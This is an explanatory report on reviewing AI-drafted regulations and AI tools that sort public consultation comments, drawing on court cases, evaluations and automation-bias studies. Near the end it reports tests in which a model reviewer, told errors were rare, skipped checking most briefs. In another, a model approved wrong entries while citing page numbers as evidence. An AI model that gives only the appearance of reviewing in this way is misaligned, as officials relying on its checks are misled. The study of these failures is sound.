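Automatic checks of whether a source supports a claim are weaker when the source is on a related topic, as HHS's fertility article was. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on citations from court opinions and briefs. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the change at least 93% of the time. In the court opinions, they detected 74% to 93% of replacements taken from elsewhere in the same document, but only 37% to 61% of changes to the page number alone. Some of the altered pages may still have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with the expected answers in only 84% to 88% of the examples they checked. But when the models missed an error, it was usually because they accepted a page that was about the right topic.

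### Rationing the support check

Reading 300 sources properly could take weeks, so an agency may have to set priorities. It should check that the sources support every sentence important enough to have its own entry in the provenance record, and every claim used to justify removing a protection.

Suppose a preamble has 300 references and 60 of them support claims of this kind. Staff read those 60 sources and a random sample of the other 240. If 12 of the 240 don't support the claims they are cited for, a sample of 30 will miss all 12 19% of the time. A sample of 52 reduces that to 5%, and staff then read 112 sources instead of 300.

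In 2015, years before ChatGPT was released, Hannes Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined earlier studies of medical journals and found that about 12% of citations seriously misrepresented the source, so an error rate of 5% is not pessimistic.

If the sample contains even one unsupported claim, staff should check the rest. If it contains none, probably fewer than 12 of the 240 claims are unsupported, but some may be. Staff can also run an automatic support check on all 240 and read any source it flags.

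The result of a check needs a clearer label than "checked". *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test of whether models can verify claims about court decisions, sorts claims as supported, refuted or not found. Reviewers easily overlook claims in the last group, because nothing in the source contradicts them. The test's examples include a plausible prison sentence or judge's name that the decision never mentions. A reviewer of the housing ministry's preamble would mark the model's claim about all tenants "not found", because the survey covered only tenants who had complained.

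### Recalculating the figures

Checking that a source is real and that the draft copies its figures correctly will not reveal errors in the source itself. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that politicians used to argue for cutting public debt. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. After they corrected the formula and revised disputed choices about data and weighting, average growth in the most indebted countries was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

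Language models make such errors harder to see, because they can produce a neat cost-benefit table without showing how they got the numbers. Suppose the housing ministry's draft says:

> The deadline will save tenants $2.6 million a year, about five times what it costs landlords.

The reviewer finds each input in its source and works out the answer without using the draft's total.

| Step | Draft | Recalculation |
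|---|---|---|
| Average deposit | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Cost of borrowing that sum for 20 days, the average delay, at 10% a year | $6.58 | $6.58 |
| Tenants who benefit each year | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| Yearly saving to tenants | $2.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Yearly cost to landlords | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

The figures in the draft are all real, but it calculates the savings as if all 400,000 tenants who move out each year got their deposits back late. Only 15% of them, or 60,000, do. With the correct number, the rule costs more than it saves. The ministry could still adopt the rule for another reason, such as that some tenants cannot borrow at all, but it would have to state that reason and could no longer justify the rule by its savings.

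The reviewer should always ask for the formulas and the original data. With both, the reviewer can fairly easily find a yearly cost compared with a ten-year benefit, prices from different years mixed together, or a "10% rise" that should be a rise of 10 percentage points.

### Deleting a false reference is not a repair

When a reviewer finds an invented source, the quickest fix is to delete the citation. The sentence it supported then looks like common knowledge, although nobody has any evidence for it.

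In January 2026, the other side in a dispute over legal fees told the court that a Delaware lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and legal principles. The next day the lawyer admitted using an AI tool and filed a corrected brief. It removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) described a corrected brief that still cited a 2002 case for the principle that people who run a company almost always have financial interests aligned with it. The case is real, but it is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. Checking only that the case exists would have missed the error in both the original and the corrected brief.

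Will also held that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 in November. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, but the lawyer had filed the brief without verifying them personally. The lawyer's side had already won the fee dispute.

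South Africa's Home Affairs department withdrew its white paper's references but kept the text. Replacing a reference is no safer than removing it unless someone checks that the new source supports the claim, as the corrected American report on children's health showed.

To repair the sentence properly, the reviewer sets aside its wording and looks for good evidence on the question, because searching for a source that fits the existing sentence is likely to turn up only studies that support it. The drafter then rewrites the sentence to match the evidence, or removes it if there is none. The reviewer also has to check everything in the document that relies on the claim. If the 15% of deposits returned late came from a false study, the 60,000 tenants and the $0.4 million are wrong as well, and so is any conclusion that depends on them.

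## Consultation papers and public comments

If the housing ministry puts its false figure of 400,000 tenants in a consultation paper, landlords and tenants will spend time responding to it. If a language model then sorts their replies badly, a letter pointing out the mistake may go unread. Consultation law covers both the paper and the replies.

### What the paper must contain

UK public bodies have no general duty to consult, but a statute, a promise or a settled practice can create one. Any consultation must then be fair. The usual test comes from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Lawyers call it the Gunning principles, and the Supreme Court approved it in Moseley v Haringey (2014). A public body must:

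- consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage
- give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond
- allow adequate time
- take the responses conscientiously into account.

In Moseley, a council consulted residents on cutting help with local tax. Its paper implied that there was no other way to cover a loss of government funding, although the council had rejected alternatives such as raising the tax or using its reserves. The Supreme Court held the consultation unlawful because the paper did not mention these alternatives. A model asked to write up an official's preferred option is likely to make the same omission, because the prompt does not include the options the official rejected.

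Courts also expect consultees to be able to test the evidence. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that the body assessing medicines for the health service had to give a drug company a working copy of its economic model, not a read-only one. In 2018 the High Court quashed a cut in fees for criminal defence lawyers, partly because ministers had relied on an analysis they never showed to consultees. The analysis contained serious statistical errors, which the lawyers could have pointed out.

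### When invented evidence means consulting again

The minister withdrew South Africa's AI policy, which contained fictitious references, after it had been open for comment for 16 days. No court is known to have ruled on whether that consultation was fair. The country's main statute on administrative procedure excludes the making of national policy, so its rules on notice and comment probably did not apply. But the constitution requires the state to encourage public participation in policy-making, and courts can strike down irrational executive decisions.

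Under the English test, the answer would depend on what the false references supported. Someone who doubted the case for a new AI commission might have searched for a nonexistent article, and someone who trusted the article might have seen no need to respond. If the false references supported only background remarks, few people would have responded differently. English courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error.

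Withdrawing the whole draft was the right choice, because nobody could tell which proposals lacked evidence. The formal notice should have come much sooner, because people could still comment on the abandoned text until June. If someone attached the immigration white paper's reference list after the public had commented, however, the list cannot have misled commenters, and there would be little reason to consult them again because of it.

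A ministry that finds a false source during a consultation should correct the paper prominently, tell everyone who has already replied and extend the deadline. If the consultation has closed, the ministry can consult again on the proposals that depended on the source. A second consultation need not take long. In 2007 the High Court ruled that a consultation on new nuclear power stations was unfair, partly because the paper said too little about costs and waste. The government started a new consultation within months and confirmed its policy in January 2008.

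US agencies face a further problem if they quietly replace a false study with a real one in the final rule, because the public has had no chance to comment on the real one. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit struck down conditions on the boards of mutual funds because the Securities and Exchange Commission had estimated their costs using material it had not put out for comment.

### The duty to answer

In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers (2015), the US Supreme Court said that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. Levin notes in an essay for the Yale Law Journal's online forum that courts had for decades treated this duty as part of the test for whether a decision was arbitrary, and that Perez turned it into a procedural step. A comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, would require a change in the rule. An agency may therefore need one sentence to answer ten thousand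 letters that say only "I oppose this", but several pages to answer one letter about a wrong formula.

The EPA planned a national rule to limit ozone-forming pollution that drifts across state borders, and commenters asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court paused the rule while the lawsuit continued because it found that the agency "offered no reasoned response". A guide to writing adverse comments by the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026) incorrectly describes the Court as invalidating the rule.

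The D.C. Circuit's warning about "severely skewed" staff summaries matters most for comments like that one. Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that the warning's limits are far from clear, and most summaries, whether written by people or models, would probably be acceptable under it. The riskiest summary is one that counts every view correctly but omits the question about states dropping out.

### How well the tools sort comments

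The UK government's Consult tool has the most published evidence. The government's Incubator for AI designed it so that software first proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes from it to every response. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government's page about the tool, puts the yearly cost of analysing consultations at about £20 million and reports that Consult was 400 times cheaper in initial tests.

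The evaluations measure agreement with human reviewers by a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Precision, P, is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts. Recall, R, is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool had found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigns only A and B, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average F1 over all the responses.

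*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of a consultation on disability benefits was much larger, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), from Britain's Department for Transport, describes a separate tool that the department and the Alan Turing Institute built on Google's Gemini models.

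| Test of assigning themes | Did reviewers see the tool's answer first? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, 11 questions that people had already analysed | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, 7 questions from live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers better than reviewers agreed with each other (the F1 between reviewers was 0.71). The test design made that result likely however good the tool was, because both reviewers separately edited Consult's answer, and two people who correct the same draft will usually differ from each other more than either differs from the draft. In the main phase, a reviewer changed 27% of the answers. If two reviewers each did that, and their changes were unrelated and never matched, they would end up with the same answer only 0.73 × 0.73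 = 53% of the time, although each agreed with Consult 73% of the time. The actual figure for two reviewers was 65%, so their changes overlapped somewhat, but they still agreed with each other less often than with Consult.

On letters from an organised campaign, Consult scored only 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first round, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In a follow-up with one reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. A jump that large suggests that the score depends heavily on how the evaluators run the check.

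The Department for Transport's blind test is therefore the most informative. The department also tested the earlier step of finding themes. The tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified (75%), with results ranging from 57% to 85% depending on the question. When officials on live consultations saw the tool's list before settling their own, the figure rose to 90%. The rise may come partly from better models and partly from officials accepting the themes they were shown.

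Neither team found signs that its tool performed differently across demographic groups. Consult's score was almost identical for people with and without a disability. The transport study recruited its respondents through an online research platform, and only seven of them had no formal qualifications, so it had little chance of detecting worse results for people who find writing difficult.

No outside body is publicly known to have tested either tool, and US agencies have released less. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists its tool for judging commenters' views in HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*. The entry for an older CDC tool, HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review*, records that staff still review every comment by hand afterwards. According to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*,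 another health agency had a language model tag comments and write first drafts of summaries, but has since retired it. The US Department of Transportation has at least tried several methods in ITS JPO's *Categorizing Public Comments for CAFE Rulemakings*, a project on fuel economy rules. No accuracy figures are publicly known for the CDC's stance tool or the Transportation Department's agentic tool.

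### Counting views and finding a flaw

Every score in the table measures how well a tool counts common views. A minister may reasonably want to know that most landlords oppose a deadline, but the people who respond are not a representative sample, and the Department for Transport advises its staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt". A tool can also rank the most common themes in the wrong order. On one question in the Scottish test, Consult put theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277, but after the reviewers' corrections, B led by 329 to 250.

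Consult's scores barely reflect whether it finds the one comment that exposes a flaw. Missing a single decisive letter among the 70,738 responses in the main phase of the benefits test would have lowered its average score by about 0.00001.

The available evidence on whether Consult can spot points missing from its list of themes is discouraging. In the Scottish test, Consult could label a response "Other" if it raised such a point. It did so 47 times, while reviewers did so 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given", so Consult had treated a reason it did not recognise as no reason. Some of the 793 were mistakes or general complaints, and reviewers later felt that a longer list of themes had covered most of them. In the benefits test, Consult had no such label, and reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, about 3,200,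 "None of the above". The developers rightly concluded that the list had missed no common theme, but officials looking for new objections should start with those 3,200 responses.

CAT looks for rare points, which its developers call "golden insights". It found 90% of those on the final list, but the developers tested this only with officials who had seen the tool's list and then read a random sample of responses. Such a sample would rarely contain a rare point that the tool had missed. The developers also hoped to use the model's own probabilities to warn users about doubtful classifications, but gave up because the model assigned a probability close to 100% to every answer, including the wrong ones.

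### Twenty thousand comments on deposits

Suppose the housing ministry's 21-day rule attracts 20,000 comments. A tool passes 1,000 to officials and sets aside the other 19,000 as routine. Five of the comments it set aside point out that the draft doesn't cover two tenants who share a deposit and move out at different times.

An official checks a random 400 of the 19,000. The expected number of the five in that sample is

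400 × 5 / 19,000 ≈ 0.1

and the chance of finding even one is about 10%. To have a 95% chance, the official would need to read about 8,600. A clean sample of 400 supports a much weaker conclusion, that probably fewer than about 140 of the 19,000 raise a new point.

A targeted search does better because new points are not spread evenly. Officials can look for features that often accompany them.

| Search | Comments flagged | Which of the five it finds |
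|---|---|---|
| Sender is an organisation | 250 | A letting agents' association and an advice charity |
| More than 500 words | 400 | The advice charity |
| Has an attachment | 150 | The letting agents' association |
| Contains terms that are rare in the other comments | 300 | Two tenants who mention a "joint lease" |

After removing overlaps, officials have 900 comments to read, which takes 75 hours at five minutes each. They find four of the five comments that raise the same problem, but miss a one-line comment from a tenant who asked in ordinary words, "What if my flatmate leaves first?" Finding any one of the five would have been enough. If each had raised a different problem, the ministry would have left one unanswered.

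The numbers are invented, but these searches do favour people with lawyers, so officials should also run one that does not depend on writing style. They can give a model the proposal and ask, for each comment, whether it mentions a fact, consequence or group of people that the proposal does not discuss. PNNL, a US national laboratory, takes a similar approach in its software, which defines a comment as a passage expressing a distinct idea that an expert should vet, rather than a whole letter. Staff can estimate how much such a search misses by adding 20 made-up comments with known new points and counting how many it returns.

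Reading every comment can also be practical. Reviewers in the Scottish test took a median of 23 seconds to check a response, while DOGE's plan allowed 0.01 seconds. At 23 seconds each, 19,000 comments would take one person about three weeks, although long letters would add to that.

### Comments written or sent by machine

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. Staff had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board, which usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. A consultant had hired CiviClick, an advocacy company that advertises AI tools, to run the email campaign.

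The headline of GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, is more certain than the article, which says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI for the campaign, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, and Planning Magazine writes only that an AI platform "may have helped". It is hard to know whether the emails decided the vote, because local governments and business groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

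The stronger evidence concerns whether the named senders consented. Staff contacted 172 of them, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the emails. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. If the five were a random sample of all the senders, the share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people who reply are probably not typical.

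In the Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent comments submitted to regulators in their names. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a group fighting limits on gas water heaters there claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.

New Mexico's attorney general examined all 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for a data centre, as Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*. About 60% were the same supportive form letter, and about 4,700, most of them opposed, came from 17 internet addresses. The attorney general did not attribute the comments to AI, but sent a letter asking the state to mark the suspect comments as unverified and to consider reopening the comment period if it could not verify them. The environment department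 had already tightened its online portal, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

False comments do the most damage when officials count comments as votes. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an early essay on ChatGPT and regulation, points out that US law generally asks agencies to weigh information, not opinion. An agency that does so is little affected if 20,000 identical emails turn out to be false. But language models can word the same argument in thousands of ways, which defeats software that groups comments by similar text, and they can invent convincing evidence. Officials should therefore check any study cited in a comment as they would check their own references before relying on it.

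Refusing AI-written comments would be a mistake. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only that a "person" submit the comment, and Brookings notes that a chatbot can help people who would not otherwise know how to write one. If a model helped a tenant explain the shared deposit problem, the draft rule still has the gap the tenant described. A false name is a reason to discount any personal story in a comment, but not to discount a legal argument that officials can check themselves.

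Limits on bulk submission help only a little. According to Brookings, the federal comment website allowed organisations to submit up to 500 comments an hour through its automated channel, or 360,000 over a 30-day comment period. Corcoran (2023) notes that the Federal Communications Commission received far more, 21.7 million comments, on its internet rules in 2017, long before ChatGPT.

### Whether cheap reading is still consideration

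Defenders of these tools point out that officials seldom read every comment themselves. Contractors have sorted comments for decades, and Cadmus' *AI for Processing Public Comments* (2026) describes how they do it for the EPA. Cadmus, which does this work and has an interest in selling the automated version, counted about 120,500 mass mailings in one set of comments, and reading every copy of the same letter adds little information. The Department for Transport says that people sometimes analyse only a sample of a large consultation, whereas its tool processes every response and saves an estimated 50–70% of the cost.

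The comparison with contractors is fair for sorting letters, but less fair for noticing those that fit no category. A contractor who finds such a letter can telephone the agency. Consult had a label for these letters but rarely applied it. A contractor may also object to an improper instruction. Government Executive reported a warning from Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights that officials could have a model delete every comment that mentions race or gender.

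Aida's deeper worry is that agencies could answer comments without thinking about them. The law requires written answers because, when only people could write them, writing an answer meant thinking about the comment. With a model, an agency could publish longer and more individual replies than ever, although nobody there had read even the best comments in full. If commenters used models too, models would be replying to comments written by models. Aida takes seriously the objection that officials are often committed to a proposal before the comments arrive, but she replies that writing a defence sometimes changes the writer's mind, and a model's first draft removes that chance.

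That argument is much stronger against models that write replies than against models that sort mail. In Raso's airline test, a 2024 model wrote replies badly. Officials could keep most of the benefit Aida describes by reading the significant comments in full and writing their own answer to each before asking a model for a draft. Cadmus reports about 1,700 unique submissions among the EPA comments.

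Erickson (2026) interviewed 26 people at state and federal agencies and found that staff who read public comments hoped AI would save time and reduce errors and bias, but also had ethical and technical concerns. One of them compared the excitement of opening the first comment on a new rule to Christmas day.

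## Human review that finds errors

Reviewers of a model's draft have to find errors in text that reads well, and they often miss them. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people both to accept wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. Most experiments measure only the acceptance of wrong advice.

### What experiments have found

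No publicly known controlled experiment has measured how many errors officials catch in an AI-drafted rule. The closest evidence on checking the figures in a preamble comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 people recruited online to check ten emissions figures. They told participants that an AI had taken each figure from a company's report, and showed the report's table on the same screen. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong.

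Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules on which emissions to count. The housing ministry's model made a similar mistake when it treated a survey of tenants who had complained as if it covered all tenants. The number was right, so a reviewer could find the error only by thinking about what it meant.

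Experts can be misled by errors in AI output too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

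In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could also see which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some versions and 2 in others. When the fair mark was 8, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from it if they believed an AI had set the 5 than if they believed a colleague had. When the fair mark was 2, it made no clear difference who they believed had set the 5. Younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most, so the staff who are keenest on a drafting tool may not be its best reviewers.

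Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. After seeing the advice, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and a wrong one to a correct one in 29. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed incorrect advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% among the general public. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent where experts did realistic tasks from their own field. Officials reviewing a rule on a subject they know may therefore do better than the people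 recruited online.

### What helps reviewers

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that people over-rely less on a machine's answer when they decide before seeing it. This doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since some of the tumour experts switched even after making their own estimates first. Before reading a draft rule, a reviewer could spend half an hour writing down what the rule should do, the best objection to it and the studies they expect the preamble to cite. Comparing this list with the draft would also help the reviewer find omissions.

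Human review works badly if the reviewer also prompted the model. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations when these confirm their professional judgement. A draft written to an official's instructions will nearly always confirm that official's judgement.

Domain knowledge seems to help more than general training about AI. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts diagnosing skin disease believed a model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Primary care doctors were not misled, and did best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation. The doctors in Pakistan were misled despite their domain knowledge, so it is not enough by itself. A precise reference such as "file 12, page 8" is probably more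 useful to a reviewer than a paragraph explaining why a claim is true.

Reviewers also need to expect errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review 40 short financial briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the model checked every figure and no errors remained. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of the briefs, and nine still contained an error after review. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference.

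In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searching cluttered images for a tool missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As language models improve and errors in their drafts become rarer, reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

The evidence on requiring extra effort from reviewers is mixed. Beck and colleagues made half their participants type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those participants made fewer corrections, but they were no less accurate overall because they also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. HUD's guide demanded more writing from staff who wanted to keep a section than from those who deleted one. An agency should require the same effort to accept a statement as to reject it, such as citing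 a page number in either case.

A bonus for the most accurate participants did not help, though it was only £0.75. People who disliked AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also raised more false alarms.

### The time a full check takes

If a draft preamble contains 300 statements to check against sources and each check takes five minutes, a full review takes 25 hours. The 12 minutes that critics of DOGE's plan cite would allow 2.4 seconds per statement, and the half hour on DOGE's slide would allow six. The participants who checked emissions figures took about 50 seconds each and still missed many errors, even with the right table already in front of them.

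More time does not guarantee a better review. The tumour experts switched to wrong answers equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further off under pressure. The people who took longer to check emissions figures were somewhat more accurate once the researchers allowed for other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Reviewers need enough time to open the source, and they need to use that time to do so.

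If writing the draft by hand would take only ten hours, as DOGE assumed, then using a model saves less time than the 25 hours spent checking its draft. But a person writing 300 sourced statements in ten hours would have only two minutes to find, read and describe the evidence for each one. A fairer comparison also counts the time needed to check a human draft. Let H be the number of hours it takes to write the preamble by hand, including opening the sources.

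| Step | Written by hand | Drafted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the draft | H hours | 2 hours |
| Check statements | 60 of the 300: 5 hours | All 300: 25 hours |
| Repair faulty statements | None found | 30, at half an hour each: 15 hours |
| Total | H + 5 hours | 42 hours |

On these assumptions, the model saves time only if H is more than 37 hours, or a little over seven minutes per statement. Skerry's claim that checking would take longer than having experts do the work is therefore true for staff who know their evidence well enough to write faster than that, but not for a preamble that would take two weeks to write by hand, where the model would halve the total time. The 37-hour threshold also depends on trusting the human drafter. If the office checked all 300 statements in both drafts, the model would save time whenever H was more than 17 hours.

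Having to check for omissions weakens the case for using a model. Someone who writes a preamble by hand has usually searched the literature already, while the reviewer of a model's draft may have to do that search to find a missing study. If the search takes 20 hours, the threshold rises from 37 hours to 57.

There are some measurements. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test by OpenAI of professional tasks in 44 occupations, found that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's version. If the expert does the whole task again whenever the model's version is not better than an expert's, the expected time is

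M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the share of tasks on which the model's version is better, and H now the time for one task by hand. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it was slower than working alone. GPT-5 won 39% and saved about 11% of the time. A model that won 80% would roughly halve it.

Lijo calculates that even a perfect model could not make this work more than about 3.6 times faster, because someone still has to spend 109 minutes reviewing. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every fault, and the experts were judging finished work, which may not have required them to open every source.

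*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports the best trial with public officials, which involved 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Some of them were given a tool based on GPT-4o. On questions about long insurance documents, staff with the tool finished in 33 minutes instead of 50, and their answers scored 17% higher. On a data analysis task, their answers scored 12% lower and they saved no time. They also did worse on document questions whose answers were spread through the text. Rule writers often face such questions, for example when they check that a definition works in every clause.

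Agencies may not use the hours they save to check drafts. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, suggests that rising expectations may be absorbing the gains. Ascher argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that reviewers' capacity should limit how much an agency uses models. Under that limit, a unit with 100 hours of review time a month could issue four such preambles, however many Gemini could write.

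The Transportation Department's capacity to review drafts is shrinking. It has lost nearly 4,000 staff, including more than 100 attorneys, according to ProPublica. If 100 attorneys had each spent 160 hours a year, a tenth of their working time, reviewing drafts, they could have completed 640 reviews of 25 hours each.

### Who should review

The person who prompted the model should correct its draft but should not be the only reviewer. They know what they meant, so they may not notice that the words mean something else. Other reviewers should bring different kinds of knowledge.

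| Reviewer | Main task | Error in the deposit rule they should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who did not prompt the model | Compare each clause with the statute and the clauses it refers to | The fine for breaching the wrong section |
| Expert on rented housing | Judge the sources and look for missing evidence and people | The definition that leaves out lodgers without a written lease |
| Economist | Recalculate the figures | Savings counted for 400,000 tenants instead of 60,000 |
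| Official who will handle complaints | Run real cases through the rule | No start date when two tenants leave at different times |

A small council writing a by-law will not have all four, but it can borrow a lawyer or a statistician from another public body for a day. Each reviewer should read the draft before seeing the others' comments, because a colleague's approval can influence a reader as much as a machine's. Ascher adds that reviewers should see the prompts, which can reveal that someone asked the model only for arguments in favour.

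Experience helps reviewers find errors, although the evidence is limited. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI-drafted hospital note that mentioned a splint nobody had fitted. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft removed the statement, and the least experienced one left it in. Junior staff can reliably confirm that a source exists, but a senior person should judge whether it supports the claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that specialist legal tools often cite real cases that do not support the claims they are cited for.

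Human review can also make a good text worse. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work lowered accuracy, partly because experts distrust algorithms and override them. The risk will grow as models improve. But the finding applies best to facts and figures, where accuracy is measurable, and a rule also contains choices that only officials can make. An agency can limit the damage by requiring reviewers who change a sourced statement to cite evidence for the change.

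### A second model as reviewer

A second model is a cheap extra check on a draft. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all 11 together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

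The number of errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the system. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of subtle errors planted in scientific papers, while two specialised open-weight reviewers found fewer than 3% of all the planted errors.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, at a cost of $0.30 per paper. At five minutes per comment, an official would need more than four hours to assess the 51 comments on an average paper. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes flagged by another checker (83%), but that the checker found only 60% of the errors they had planted.

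Some checks catch few errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers asked a model to check a table containing deliberate errors. It approved nine of ten wrong dates, missed rows and columns the researchers had swapped, and gave page numbers as evidence for the swapped entries. A newer model would probably do better, but an official reading such a report would have thought the check was careful.

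The reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the drafting model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern between language models and a different kind of AI judge. If a misconception about deposits is common in the training data, several models may approve it, and their agreement would be weak evidence that it is true.

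In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. One review by Claude in a new session and one by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than one from a different developer. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than Claude.

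A sensible arrangement is to give a strong model from another developer the source files, but not the drafting conversation, and ask it to list possible errors for a person to settle. The official still has to look for omissions, because nothing in the draft reveals them, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out.

### Testing the review with planted errors

An agency can measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting some in a draft and counting how many they catch. Airport security systems do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans, which also keeps the screeners alert.

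An agency can test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of a finished draft. Someone who will not take part in the review makes the changes and keeps a list of them. The reviewers then work with their usual time and tools. They should know that the agency runs such tests, but not what it planted. The errors should resemble real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes useful types, including changed numbers, strengthened claims and reversed trends. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to find, and making good ones required deleting text as well as altering it.

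Suppose the housing ministry plants 20 errors in its preamble.

| Planted error | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A changed number | 5 | 5 |
| A claim stretched from "some landlords" to "most landlords" | 5 | 4 |
| A reversed trend | 5 | 4 |
| A deleted exception or contrary study | 5 | 1 |

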